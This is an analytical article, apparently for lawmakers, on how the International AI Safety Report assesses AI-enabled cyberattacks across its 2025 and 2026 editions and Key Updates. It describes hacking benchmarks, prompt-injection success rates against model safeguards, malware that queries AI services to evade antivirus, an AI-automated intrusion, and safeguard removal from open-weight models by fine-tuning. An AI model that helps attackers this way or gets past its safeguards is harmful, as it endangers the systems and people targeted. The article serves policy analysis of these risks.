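# The International AI Safety Report on cyberattacks, and whether lawmakers use it

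## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who stands behind it?

The International AI Safety Report is a review, written for governments, of the scientific research on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, from drafting text to writing computer code. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they bring and how to manage those risks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Cyberattacks are one of many risks the report covers, and they take up about seven pages in each of the two full editions so far.

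### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, announced the report at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A few months later the government named a first panel of 32 advisers. According to The Independent, they included representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The UK commissioned Bengio as chair, according to the government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice on the drafting principles. Cyber risk was part of the brief from the start. The summit's joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, referred to particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list cybersecurity among the examples it gave.

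An Interim Report came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, but part of it was already out of date. The writing had ended on 5 December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI shared early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. In a chair's note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended.

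The team publishes shorter reports, called Key Updates, between full editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), explains that AI can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks, so one publication a year can't keep pace. It came out in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks, including cyber risks. The second covered safeguards and risk management, and the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) page dates it to 25 November.

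The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. The team narrowed its focus to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the 2025 chapters on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. It kept the cyber chapter but renamed it from "Cyber offence" to "Cyberattacks".

The February edition still seems to be the latest as of early October 2026. It was the one presented at a September release event at Daystar University in Kenya, judging by The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. A legislator who cited the report today would be citing a text that is eight months old and based on older research.

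### Who writes it, and who answers for it

The chair has final responsibility. A team of more than thirty writers worked under him on the 2026 edition, led by Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the government-nominated panel, to a group of senior advisers that included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate", so no reviewer or government had a veto. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these companies could comment on the assessment of their own models. OpenAI was not on the equivalent list in 2025.

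People often compare the report to the work of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate change, and the UK government said at the outset that IPCC practice had inspired the drafting principles. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while the AI report's nominated panel gives "technical feedback only". This means diplomats can't water the text down, but also that nobody can treat it as something governments have agreed to. When experts disagree, the drafting principles say the report should explain where and why, and they allow the text to include dissenting views.

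In 2026, the secretariat that runs the project had nine members from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, and five from Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal that Bengio founded. The British government also owns the copyright, which raises a fair question about the report's independence. Bengio wrote in his 2025 foreword that the UK had agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and both editions state that the writers had full discretion over the content. These are promises about process, and the published list of contributors is at least consistent with them, since the UK's representative is one of more than thirty panel members.

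An asterisk beside a citation number marks a source from industry, which matters a good deal for the cyber material. In the first Key Update, a chart from Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, has an asterisk, while a chart from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, doesn't. AI companies supply much of the public evidence about hackers using AI because they can see misuse on their own servers that nobody else can see. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies when they say that evidence of real-world attacks has grown. An asterisk doesn't mean a claim is false, but it lets a legislator notice that the company making the claim also sells the product.

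The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and neither it nor its panel endorses any regulatory approach. The 2025 edition "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported it. The 2026 edition softens this to "does not necessarily represent". As chair, Yoshua Bengio is responsible for the text roughly as an editor would be, even though it may not express his views. He also keeps the role separate from his own views in public. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he argued as a researcher, not as chair, that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI.

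Lawmakers can cite the report for facts about AI and cyberattacks, but they can't truthfully say it recommends a rule.

### Which governments are on the panel

The January 2025 edition names 33 panel members, one each for 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had joined since the first announcement. The 2026 edition names the same three organisations and 29 of those 30 countries, all except the United States, which left.

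The 2026 edition describes the panel as coming from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is true only if you count the two together, for a total of 32. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a summary on the chair's own website, puts the number of countries at 29.

The United States still had a listed member in July 2025, months after Donald Trump returned to office. Its member in January 2025 was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. The 4 July 2025 version of the UK government's list of members for the *International AI Safety Report* names Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the same department. That version shows vacancies for Australia and the Philippines, both of which are back in the 2026 edition. Both Key Updates of autumn 2025 still refer to 30 countries, but they give only the number and a link, so they are weak evidence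 that an American was still taking part. At the launch in February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one.

It is unclear why the United States declined, and the Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment. The refusal fits a wider pattern. In September 2025 the United States told the UN Security Council that it opposed all multilateral AI governance initiatives, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. A year later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, even as it set up a two-way dialogue with China, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Neither source mentions the report. A general dislike of multilateral bodies seems a likelier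 reason than an objection to any particular chapter, but that is a guess.

The United States government left, and American scientists stayed. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT are among the 2026 writers.

Governments also nominated people with different kinds of jobs. In January 2025 the EU's member was an official of the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, and Singapore's came from the agency that regulates its media and data sectors. Brazil's was a university professor, and Japan's was a senior executive at Sony. Some of these people work close to those who draft rules on AI, while others have no role in lawmaking.

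### Some cyber vocabulary

Suppose a criminal wants to steal patient records. He picks a hospital, surveys its computers, finds a way into one, works his way to the machine that holds the records, and copies them. These steps make up the *attack chain*. An AI system might help with one step or several, and the difference matters a great deal.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that makes a break-in possible, such as a login page that mishandles an oddly formed password. An *exploit* is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw. A vulnerability can go unnoticed for years, and someone who finds one may not have a working exploit for it, let alone have used it on a hospital.

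A *capture-the-flag task* is a hacking exercise in which the solver must break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of data, the flag. Researchers like to test AI systems this way because success is easy to check. The method's weakness is that the exercises are designed to be solvable and usually leave out the defenders who would be watching a real network.

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have, so it depends on what those tools are. If 10 novices in 100 can complete some step of an attack with a search engine, and 25 in 100 can do it with a new AI model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. But if 22 in 100 could already do it with last year's free model, the new model adds only 3 points. Two studies can therefore correctly report very different uplift for the same system if they compare it with different tools.

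Finally, *dual use* means that the same ability can serve good and bad ends. The second Key Update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), gives the example of strong coding skills, which make an AI system valuable to honest users but could also help someone mount a cyberattack. This makes laws hard to draft, because a definition that covers every system able to find vulnerabilities will also cover the tool that the hospital's security staff use to find them before attackers do.

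### Five grades of use

Lawmakers can use the report in stronger and weaker ways. Five grades, from strongest to weakest, keep them apart.

1. **Cited in operative text.** The binding provisions of a law name the report, for instance in a definition or in a duty to take account of it. A court or regulator would then have to consider it.
2. **Cited in recitals, findings or preparatory documents.** Recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, and findings do a similar job in American statutes. Preparatory documents include committee analyses, expert reports, consultations and impact assessments. A citation here is evidence that the people making the law had the report in front of them, though it binds nobody.
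3. **Cited in government strategy or guidance.** The executive relies on the report to explain a policy, outside any legislative text.
4. **Cited only by witnesses, members or researchers in a legislature.** Someone raised the report in a hearing, a debate or a briefing paper, and the law itself may owe nothing to it.
5. **Similar wording with no citation.** The law describes cyber harm much as the report does but never mentions it.

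The last grade is very weak evidence. The Bletchley Declaration listed cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI six months before the Interim Report came out, so a law may resemble the report because both draw on the declaration. Even a bill that cites the report has not used its evidence on cyberattacks if it cites the report only on biological weapons or for its definition of general-purpose AI.

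None of the five grades covers what governments most often do with the report, which is to back it. In its press release for the 2026 edition, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report called it "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" with nominees from various countries. Most of those countries nominated someone in early 2024, before writing began, so their nominations don't show that they back its findings. The UK government expects panel members to share and promote the findings at home, and some governments help with this. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page, for example, summarises the findings and names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO. The page publicises the report but places no duty on anyone who drafts Australian law.

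The report is public, so any legislature can cite it, and a committee in Washington or Sacramento can quote it even though the US government declined to sign it.

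## What did the January 2025 report conclude about AI and cyberattacks?

Before the January 2025 report, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, May 2024) found "no substantial evidence yet" that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks and so tip the balance in favour of attackers. Its section on cyber offence was less than two pages long.

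The AI systems of that spring could solve basic hacking exercises and break into a very poorly protected website. The report includes a diagram of such a break-in, in which a novice gives the model some security textbooks and a target website, and the model tries different attacks until one works, then describes it to the novice. The systems failed at tasks with many steps because those tasks require planning. According to the report, AI that learned to plan might navigate complex networks and exploit flaws at scale without human direction.

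Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues also expected AI to make attacks cheaper and to let less skilled people attempt them, above all in social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or money. The report's most concrete figure on this is in its chapter on fake content. In a sample of email accounts, "novel social engineering attacks" rose by 135% between January and February 2023, and they repeated the suggestion that ChatGPT's sudden popularity explained the rise. This is weak evidence, because the figure comes from an industry source and the link to ChatGPT rests on timing.

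The phrase "no substantial evidence" described what researchers had shown by the spring of 2024, so it didn't mean that AI couldn't help attackers.

### "Growing but currently limited"

The January 2025 edition has a longer cyber chapter, section 2.1.3, and a different main judgement. Bengio and his co-authors wrote that attackers were beginning to use general-purpose AI, "presenting growing but currently limited risks". They wrote that AI systems had shown ability in tasks of low and medium complexity. AI added to the risk by letting one attacker work faster and run many operations in parallel, and by reducing the skill needed for each step.

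Several facts supported the word "limited". No published AI system had broken into a real network on its own. Older methods still dominated the search for software flaws, and AI models could not beat human experts. Experts also had to add a lot of their own knowledge to an AI system before it was much use for exploiting flaws, and according to the report, this had not changed since May.

The evidence had changed on finding and exploiting flaws, where the International AI Safety Report described "significant progress". Its main evidence was a chart of three tests, all run on 2024 models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

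| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge | 21% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 79% (o1, September 2024) |
| Cybench, 40 capture-the-flag tasks | 10% (Claude 3 Opus, March 2024) | 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) |
| OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tasks, high-school level | 20% | 43% |

### What the scores measured

The rise from 21% with GPT-4o to 79% with o1 was measured in laboratory tests on material from the AI Cyber Challenge, not in the competition itself. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran the competition, in which teams built systems to find, exploit and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. For one part of it, the organisers planted flaws in a copy of Nginx, a widely used web server, and later published the copy with the solutions. *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tested commercial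 language models on the 14 published flaws.

The researchers gave each model the source files that contained the flaw and the code of the small program that feeds inputs to the server. They also told it which alarm a successful input would set off in the sanitizer, a tool that watches a running program and reports when it mishandles memory. They had already repaired the other 13 flaws so that these would not distract the model. The model then had to write an input that triggered the alarm. If it failed, it saw the result, criticised its own attempt and tried again, up to 15 times in all.

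Bengio describes this as "autonomously detecting" vulnerabilities, which overstates what the model did. It never had to search a large body of code for the suspicious file, and it only had to set off an alarm on a test machine, which is still some way from controlling someone's server. The skill was real and useful, but narrower than the chart suggests.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. With 14 flaws, each success moves the score by about seven points, and 79% and 21% correspond to 11 and 3 successes. A later revision of the study by Ristea and Mavroudis gives 13 successes to o1-preview, the early version of o1, 5 to GPT-4o, and only 9 to the finished o1. One caption in the revision still puts o1-preview at nearly 65%, which matches 11 successes out of 17. The flaws are numbered up to 17, with three numbers missing, so the same 11 successes may well have produced both the 65% and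 the 79%. The gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o is large in either version, but lawmakers shouldn't rely on the 79% figure.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) set a harder test, with 40 tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions. Each language model controlled a Linux computer by typing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. In one task, the target is a login page that asks for a one-time password as well as a username and password. The username and password are both "admin" and are in a file the model can read, and a programming mistake lets an attacker skip the one-time password. The model has to find both weaknesses and use them together to retrieve the hidden text.

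The researchers also measured how hard each task was for people, using the time the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at tasks that people had solved faster succeeded. The overall scores of 10% and 17.5% amount to 4 and 7 tasks out of 40, so the progress in the chart is three more solved tasks.

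Eleven minutes was the fastest team's time in a contest, and most security staff would need longer. Bengio also cites research in which some models, including pairs where one model advised another, did about as well as people who had around 35 minutes per task. The two figures don't conflict, because the second is a time limit rather than a fastest time. Both indicate that the AI of late 2024 could handle tasks about as hard as a short, self-contained puzzle.

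Results from the AI companies were mixed. OpenAI's new model did better on the company's internal exercises, but OpenAI still rated its cyber risk as low. Google found that Gemini 1.5 did no better than earlier versions on capture-the-flag tests and improved only on simple offensive tasks. The chart can't show a result like Google's because it includes only the best new model of each month.

Some of the people who produced this evidence also worked on the report. Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the Nginx study, was in the writing group, and Percy Liang, who worked on Cybench, was a senior adviser. Such overlap is normal when specialists review their own field, and both studies are open about their methods, but it is relevant to weighing the chart.

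### One real flaw, and some real hackers

Tests that use planted flaws or puzzles don't show whether AI can find flaws in ordinary software. The report gives one prominent example of AI doing so. Google used an AI system called Big Sleep to find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Such a flaw is called a "zero-day" because the software's developers have had zero days to fix it. This one was then fixed. The executive summary of the January 2025 edition adds that a system of this kind had human assistance, which the cyber chapter doesn't mention.

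Big Sleep's find is better evidence than any score in the chart that AI could be useful in the real world. But it is a single case reported by Google, and one success doesn't show how often such a system fails. The report also cited work in which teams of AI agents found previously unknown but fairly simple flaws.

According to Bengio, state-sponsored hacking groups had reportedly used general-purpose AI to translate technical papers, study publicly known flaws, and read up on satellite communication protocols. They also used it to get help with scripts and error messages and to find ways to hide malicious software from security tools. Most of this is routine work that a competent hacker could have done with a search engine and a colleague's help. These examples don't show how much time the groups saved or whether any attack succeeded because of AI.

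The list comes from a Microsoft post from February 2024, three months before the Interim Report, whose cyber section does not mention state hackers. So when the January edition says that attackers "are beginning" to use AI, only part of the change from May reflects new behaviour, and the rest reflects a choice about what to cover. The January edition also draws on an OpenAI report from October 2024, so this evidence came from companies that sell AI.

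### Why an unknown network is harder than source code

The International AI Safety Report distinguishes between reading a program's source code to find flaws and breaking into somebody's computers. It found that AI had improved a lot at finding flaws, but had "low to moderate success" at breaking in.

When a model has the source code, it has the information it needs to find the flaw. It can read the whole file, try an input, and find out at once whether the program crashed. In the Nginx study, it could do so 15 times at no risk. An intruder trying to steal the hospital's patient records starts with almost no information and can't see the software from the inside. He has to get through the whole attack chain unnoticed, and he may have to drop his plan halfway because a guess about the network was wrong.

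The International AI Safety Report gave two main reasons why such work had resisted full automation. It demands extreme precision, since one wrong character can make an approach fail. It also involves several complicated subtasks, with no one to explain them and no clear sign of whether the last step worked. The Cybench results fit this. By breaking a task into smaller questions, the researchers supplied guidance that a real target never gives.

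The International AI Safety Report used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to show which part of an attack still needed people. Attackers survey the network and break in by hand, then release software that spreads without further help. The break-in is technically difficult and often fails, and state-sponsored groups hoped to speed it up with AI. Even modest help with the break-in could matter more than better ransomware, because the ransomware already spreads by itself.

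The chapter's opening summary and its main text give different impressions of how much skill an attacker still needed. According to the summary, malicious actors "of varying skill levels" could use these capabilities. According to the main text, reading public information faster doesn't make anyone an expert, and experts still had to guide the AI on the hard steps. Both can be true if AI helped beginners with easy steps and experts with hard ones, but a lawmaker who read only the summary would probably think beginners were more dangerous than the evidence showed.

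### When would AI favour the attackers?

The writers declined to say that AI helps attackers more than defenders. In their view it was likely to do so only under one of two conditions:

1. AI automates the tasks needed for an attack but not the tasks needed for the matching defence.
2. The most advanced AI is within reach of attackers but not equally available to all defenders.

Hardware tampering illustrates the first condition. Researchers had used general-purpose AI to help design hidden backdoors in chips. The attacker decides how well to hide a backdoor, while the defender has to search for it without knowing where it is. The chapter cites Stuxnet, malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear facilities by manipulating industrial equipment, as an example of the physical damage an attack can do. It adds that there was no public evidence that anyone had used AI to automate such attacks. Defenders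 have advantages too, such as AI that checks a chip for weaknesses while engineers are still designing it.

The International AI Safety Report uses hospitals and electricity substations as examples of the second condition. Hospitals hold very sensitive data but may adopt AI defences late because they have little money for security and a mix of old systems. Substation operators also move slowly because they have strict, justified rules about new technology. Small firms may be unable to afford the tools, while criminals face none of these constraints.

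Old software makes the problem worse. A company can run an AI tool over new code before releasing it, but a huge amount of code already in use has never been checked this way. Even after someone finds a flaw, administrators need time to test and install the fix. The report cited Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that exposed systems for weeks after a fix was available. It predicted a "critical transition period" in which defenders would still be checking old code while attackers used AI to search the same code.

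The word "only" makes the two conditions sound reassuring. Read literally, though, the second is met if even one hospital lacks tools that a criminal gang has, and the chapter's examples suggest that many did. The examples also blur the difference between being unable to get the tools, which is what the condition concerns, and taking years to approve them, which is the substation's problem. Subsidies or free licences would help the small firm but do very little for the substation. According to the chapter's summary, AI's ultimate effect on the balance "remains unclear", which is a more careful claim.

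### Gaps in the evidence, and tests that mislead

The report named two main gaps. First, researchers had seldom tested AI on complete, realistic attacks, such as one on a working model of an industrial plant, and they often had no human results to compare with, though Cybench's solving times partly met that need. Second, nearly all of the scores measured AI acting alone, although a hacker who uses AI as an assistant is a likelier threat.

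Test scores can also be too high or too low. They are too high if a model saw the answers in training, which can happen because many tests use code from public sites such as GitHub, and blogs publish step-by-step solutions. Ristea and Mavroudis chose the Nginx flaws partly because the organisers had published them so recently. Zhang and colleagues also picked recent tasks. Nearly half of the 40 dated from after December 2023, when the training data ended for every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model, which has the higher of the two Cybench scores in the chart, had newer training data, so the recent tasks gave less protection against an inflated score. This doesn't show that it had seen the answers.

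Test scores understate a system's ability when testers fail to get the best out of it. In Cybench, giving the model a fuller terminal or web search improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results and worsened GPT-4o's, so no single set-up was fair to both. Scores also count a near miss as a failure. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a case where Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right weakness and wrote an almost correct request, but sent it to a page that did not exist. The same request to the site's front page would have worked. A person with moderate experience could have fixed that in a minute, so a model that scores zero on its own may still help a hacker considerably.

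Leaked answers inflate scores that lawmakers can see, while near misses and poor set-ups hide ability that nobody has measured. The chapter doesn't estimate the size of either error, so it is hard to say which was larger in 2024.

### The chair's late warning

A footnote to the chapter's opening summary points to a note by the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, about o3, an OpenAI model whose results appeared after the report was written. The note gives no cyber scores for o3. Bengio argued instead that earlier gains in programming and science had brought new evidence of cyber risk, so a large new gain might do the same. He thought o3 could also help defenders, and he wrote that nothing so far confirmed or ruled out "major novel and/or immediate risks".

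The note also explains why he expected progress to continue. Developers had found that a model can solve harder problems if it gets more computing power to work on each one, a method called inference scaling. This makes every answer more expensive, but R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, showed that researchers were already bringing the cost down. For cyber offence, this makes Cybench's 11-minute limit less reassuring. If the limit was partly due to the cost of letting models think longer, lowering that cost would raise it.

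### Research that serves both sides, and models that anyone can download

The January 2025 report identified two difficulties for any rule on AI and hacking. One is dual use. Defenders need offensive research too. A security team, for example, finds weaknesses in a hospital's systems by attacking them with permission. Restricting such work could weaken a country's own security, especially if other countries didn't do the same. The report advised governments to look for ways to reduce misuse without restricting defensive uses, but didn't specify any.

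The second difficulty is open-weight models. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. This lets researchers study and repair the model, and it gives smaller companies and poorer countries models they could never afford to build. It also lets attackers strip out the safeguards or train the model further for hacking. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can correct a mistake for all users at once, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. Bengio points out that Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the leading open models of 2024, fits on a USB stick.

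Open models also make misuse harder to document. The accounts of state hackers using AI came from companies that could monitor their own services. A developer has little or no way to monitor what people do with a downloaded copy, so a government that relied on company reports would miss almost all misuse of downloaded copies.

The International AI Safety Report described broad agreement that governments should judge open releases of AI models by their *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models or ordinary tools. The test is sensible, but the report noted that if each new model adds only a little risk over the last, every release can pass while the total keeps growing. In its view, a regulator or company would therefore have to set a tolerable level of risk before measuring any additions to it. That would have been hard to do for hacking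 in January 2025, because the marginal risk studies it described dealt with biological weapons and fake sexual images, and the report gave no comparable figure for cyberattacks.

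## How did the Key Updates and the 2026 edition change that conclusion?

The January 2025 judgement was that AI presented "growing but currently limited" cyber risks. The first Key Update, published in October 2025, has only three paragraphs on hacking. In them, Bengio dropped the word "limited" and wrote that AI was helping both attackers and defenders. As in January, he said it was unclear which side would gain more.

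### October 2025: an old forecast

The three paragraphs open with a forecast from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that assesses threats to the country's computer systems. As Bengio reported it, general-purpose AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective and efficient by 2027, and would also help defenders. British government analysts use "almost certainly" to mean a probability of at least 95%.

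The original forecast, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025 and is a little narrower. The analysts were nearly certain that AI would make "elements of" cyber intrusions more effective, leading to more frequent and more intense threats. They expected better versions of existing methods rather than new kinds of attack. They thought that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit, while novices would improve from a low base. They also judged it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. The near-certain claim is fairly modest, and a lawmaker who quotes it should also quote the "unlikely" judgment.

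The forecast wasn't new either. In January 2024, four months before the Interim Report, NCSC analysts wrote that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The forecast therefore can't explain why the judgement changed between May 2024 and October 2025.

In January 2025, Bengio named two conditions under which AI would probably favour attackers, one of which was that defenders lacked equal access to the best systems. The NCSC analysts saw only a "remote chance" that all defenders would have AI tools by 2027. They expected some systems to keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion to fall behind. If they are right, Bengio's condition about access will hold.

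After a passage on how good AI had become at finding flaws, Bengio also wrote that, "as a result", the time available to fix a flaw after its disclosure had shrunk to days in some cases. The NCSC analysts he cites wrote that the time had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further, but they did not attribute the existing reduction to AI. The shorter time is a problem for a hospital that needs weeks to test each fix, whatever the cause, but it is weak evidence about AI.

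### Who found 77% of the flaws?

The Key Update reports results from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose planted Nginx flaws had produced the January report's 79% figure. According to Bengio, one AI system found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code.

The organisers' own account, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), contradicts this. Seven teams each entered one system, and together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA gave no separate figure for the winner, Team Atlanta. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research went into another finalist's system, also credits the 77% to all seven systems "collectively".

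The Key Update's percentages are also out of date. Its 77% comes from 54 flaws found out of the 70 that DARPA first said it had planted. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the results to 86% found and 68% patched. The Key Update therefore attributes the combined results of seven systems to one, and understates those results. At the semi-final a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%.

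The corrected result is still impressive. In the Nginx test, the researchers gave each model the files that contained the flaw, while the finalists' systems had to search millions of lines of code. Those systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152. DARPA released four of the seven systems to the public on the day it announced the results, so attackers can download them as easily as defenders can.

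But the systems also patched four in five of the planted flaws they found. January's other condition was that AI automates the tasks needed for an attack but not those needed for the matching defence. For flaws in open-source code, AI seems to be automating both, though somebody still has to install the patch, which the competition didn't test.

### The main near-term threat in October

Bengio found that AI systems were still poor at carrying out whole attacks without human guidance, so he named people working with AI as the main near-term threat. This was a change of emphasis from January, when he had complained that nearly all test scores measured AI acting alone. But he cited no new measurements of human hackers using AI assistants.

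AI companies' accounts of misuse by state-linked and criminal groups listed much the same routine tasks as in January. Europol, the EU's police agency, had reported a rise in malicious language models for sale online, making it easier to get into crime. German and French security agencies had examined AI coding assistants, which can introduce flaws into widely used software. This can happen without anyone misusing the AI, when a well-meaning programmer accepts its suggestions.

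Bengio said attackers have an advantage because they need only one serious flaw, while defenders have to find and fix all of them. But he also said an attack usually takes several steps, and each one gives the defender a chance to notice it.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), an article that accompanied the update, added two figures. In one study, the best models' success rate at writing a working exploit for a known flaw in a single attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. The number of confirmed zero-days rose from seven with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 22 with GPT-5. The zero-day counts are comparable only if both models searched the same software for about as long, and the article does not state whether they did.

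### November 2025: can safeguards stop a hacker?

The second Key Update does not assess cyberattacks, but its findings on safeguards apply to them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, reported on *prompt injection*, which means giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Sophisticated attackers could succeed about half the time if they had ten tries. The figure comes from AI developers and covers major models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

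If every try had the same independent chance of success, 50% in ten tries would mean about 7% per try, and someone who made fifty tries would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company might close the account long before the fiftieth. The 50% figure also doesn't measure how often a criminal gets useful help with hacking, since a model whose safeguards fail may still give bad advice.

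Some developers instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. This shows promise for weapons but looks less promising for hacking, because hacking uses the same coding skills that customers pay for.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, increase the risk. Bengio and colleagues found that these models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that the gap had narrowed. Researchers have tried to make harmful knowledge hard to recover from open-weight models, but others have recovered it by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. If that pattern holds, a hacking skill that appears in a closed model one year will probably be available the next in an open-weight model with no working safeguards.

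The other half of the second Key Update covers company rules. At least 12 companies had published or announced a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which describes how the company plans to test and control its most capable models. Most frameworks cover cyber capabilities, weapons and autonomous behaviour. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as a certain level of hacking ability, and lists the protections the company will apply if a model crosses it.

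One weakness of these frameworks is that many of the measures are voluntary. Another is that companies often don't explain how a capability would lead to real harm, so it is hard to judge whether a threshold is in the right place. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst on securing their models' weights. Anyone who steals the weights can use the model without the company's monitoring. In its summary of the update, the Australian government adds that outsiders have difficulty verifying the commitments.

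Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help with biological weapons, not because of hacking.

### February 2026: strong evidence of use, uncertain effects

The second full edition covers research published before December 2025. In its cyber chapter, Bengio and colleagues found "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI. They were uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, which evidence of use alone cannot show.

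Evidence that attackers use AI was broader than in 2025. Underground markets sold ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware to people with little skill. Security researchers had found experimental malware that gets new code from an AI service while it runs, to evade antivirus software. The malware can no longer get new code once the provider suspends the account. Putting the AI model inside the malware would avoid this, but current models were too large.

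The most dramatic case was an intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attacker used Anthropic's models to automate 80–90% of the effort, and people stepped in only at critical decision points. Bengio and colleagues describe the case in one sentence and don't name the company.

The percentage comes from Anthropic itself, and it is unclear what unit "effort" is measured in. If it means working time, an attacker who does the remaining 10–20% by hand could run five to ten intrusions in the time one used to take. If it means the number of actions, the time saved could be much smaller, because the few decisions left to people may be the slow and difficult ones. This is a single case, but it shows that an attacker completed most of a real operation with AI, whereas the January 2025 edition could only list separate tasks that AI helped with.

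Nobody had reported an end-to-end autonomous attack, in which AI carries out the whole attack chain. A possible reason is that, in tests, AI systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and couldn't recover from simple errors without a person's help. In the chapter's opening summary, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "cannot yet" execute attacks autonomously. In the main text, they wrote more carefully that there were no reports of such an attack in the real world. The main text's statement is better to quote, because an attack run on a downloaded model could easily go unreported. Events after February 2026 have tested both statements.

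### How much did AI contribute?

Bengio and colleagues tried to separate attackers' use of AI from its effect in a table of four threat types. For each type, they gave the trend between 2024 and 2025, the evidence that attackers use AI, and a judgement of AI's contribution.

| Threat type | Trend | AI's contribution to the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Very likely |
| Influence operations | High and steady | Likely |
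| Stealing data and passwords | Increase | Appears limited, probably secondary to other factors |
| Developing attacks and exploits | Increase | Appears to have contributed, but probably secondary |

Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, according to one of the sources. But Bengio and colleagues point out that some of any increase may come from better detection.

Their reasons for "very likely" are that AI is clearly capable of phishing and that several sources report multiple attackers using it for that. These are reasons to believe that attackers use AI, but they don't show that there would have been fewer attacks without it. So even the highest grade in the table is an informed guess about cause and effect.

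The comments on the two lower grades differ. On data theft, Bengio and colleagues wrote that some attackers would be unlikely to have launched their attacks without AI. This suggests that AI did make some criminals more capable, even if there are too few of them to change the totals. On exploits, they found it unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own skill.

The cyber chapter excludes phishing and other attacks that work purely by tricking people, and the table includes them only for comparison. As a result, the threat to which AI is most likely to have contributed falls outside the chapter, and the threats inside it get the weaker grades. The edition also covers influence operations in a separate section. Anyone who relies only on this chapter to write a law on "AI-enabled cyberattacks" could easily leave out deceptive emails, which the Interim Report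 had treated as one of AI's main contributions to hacking.

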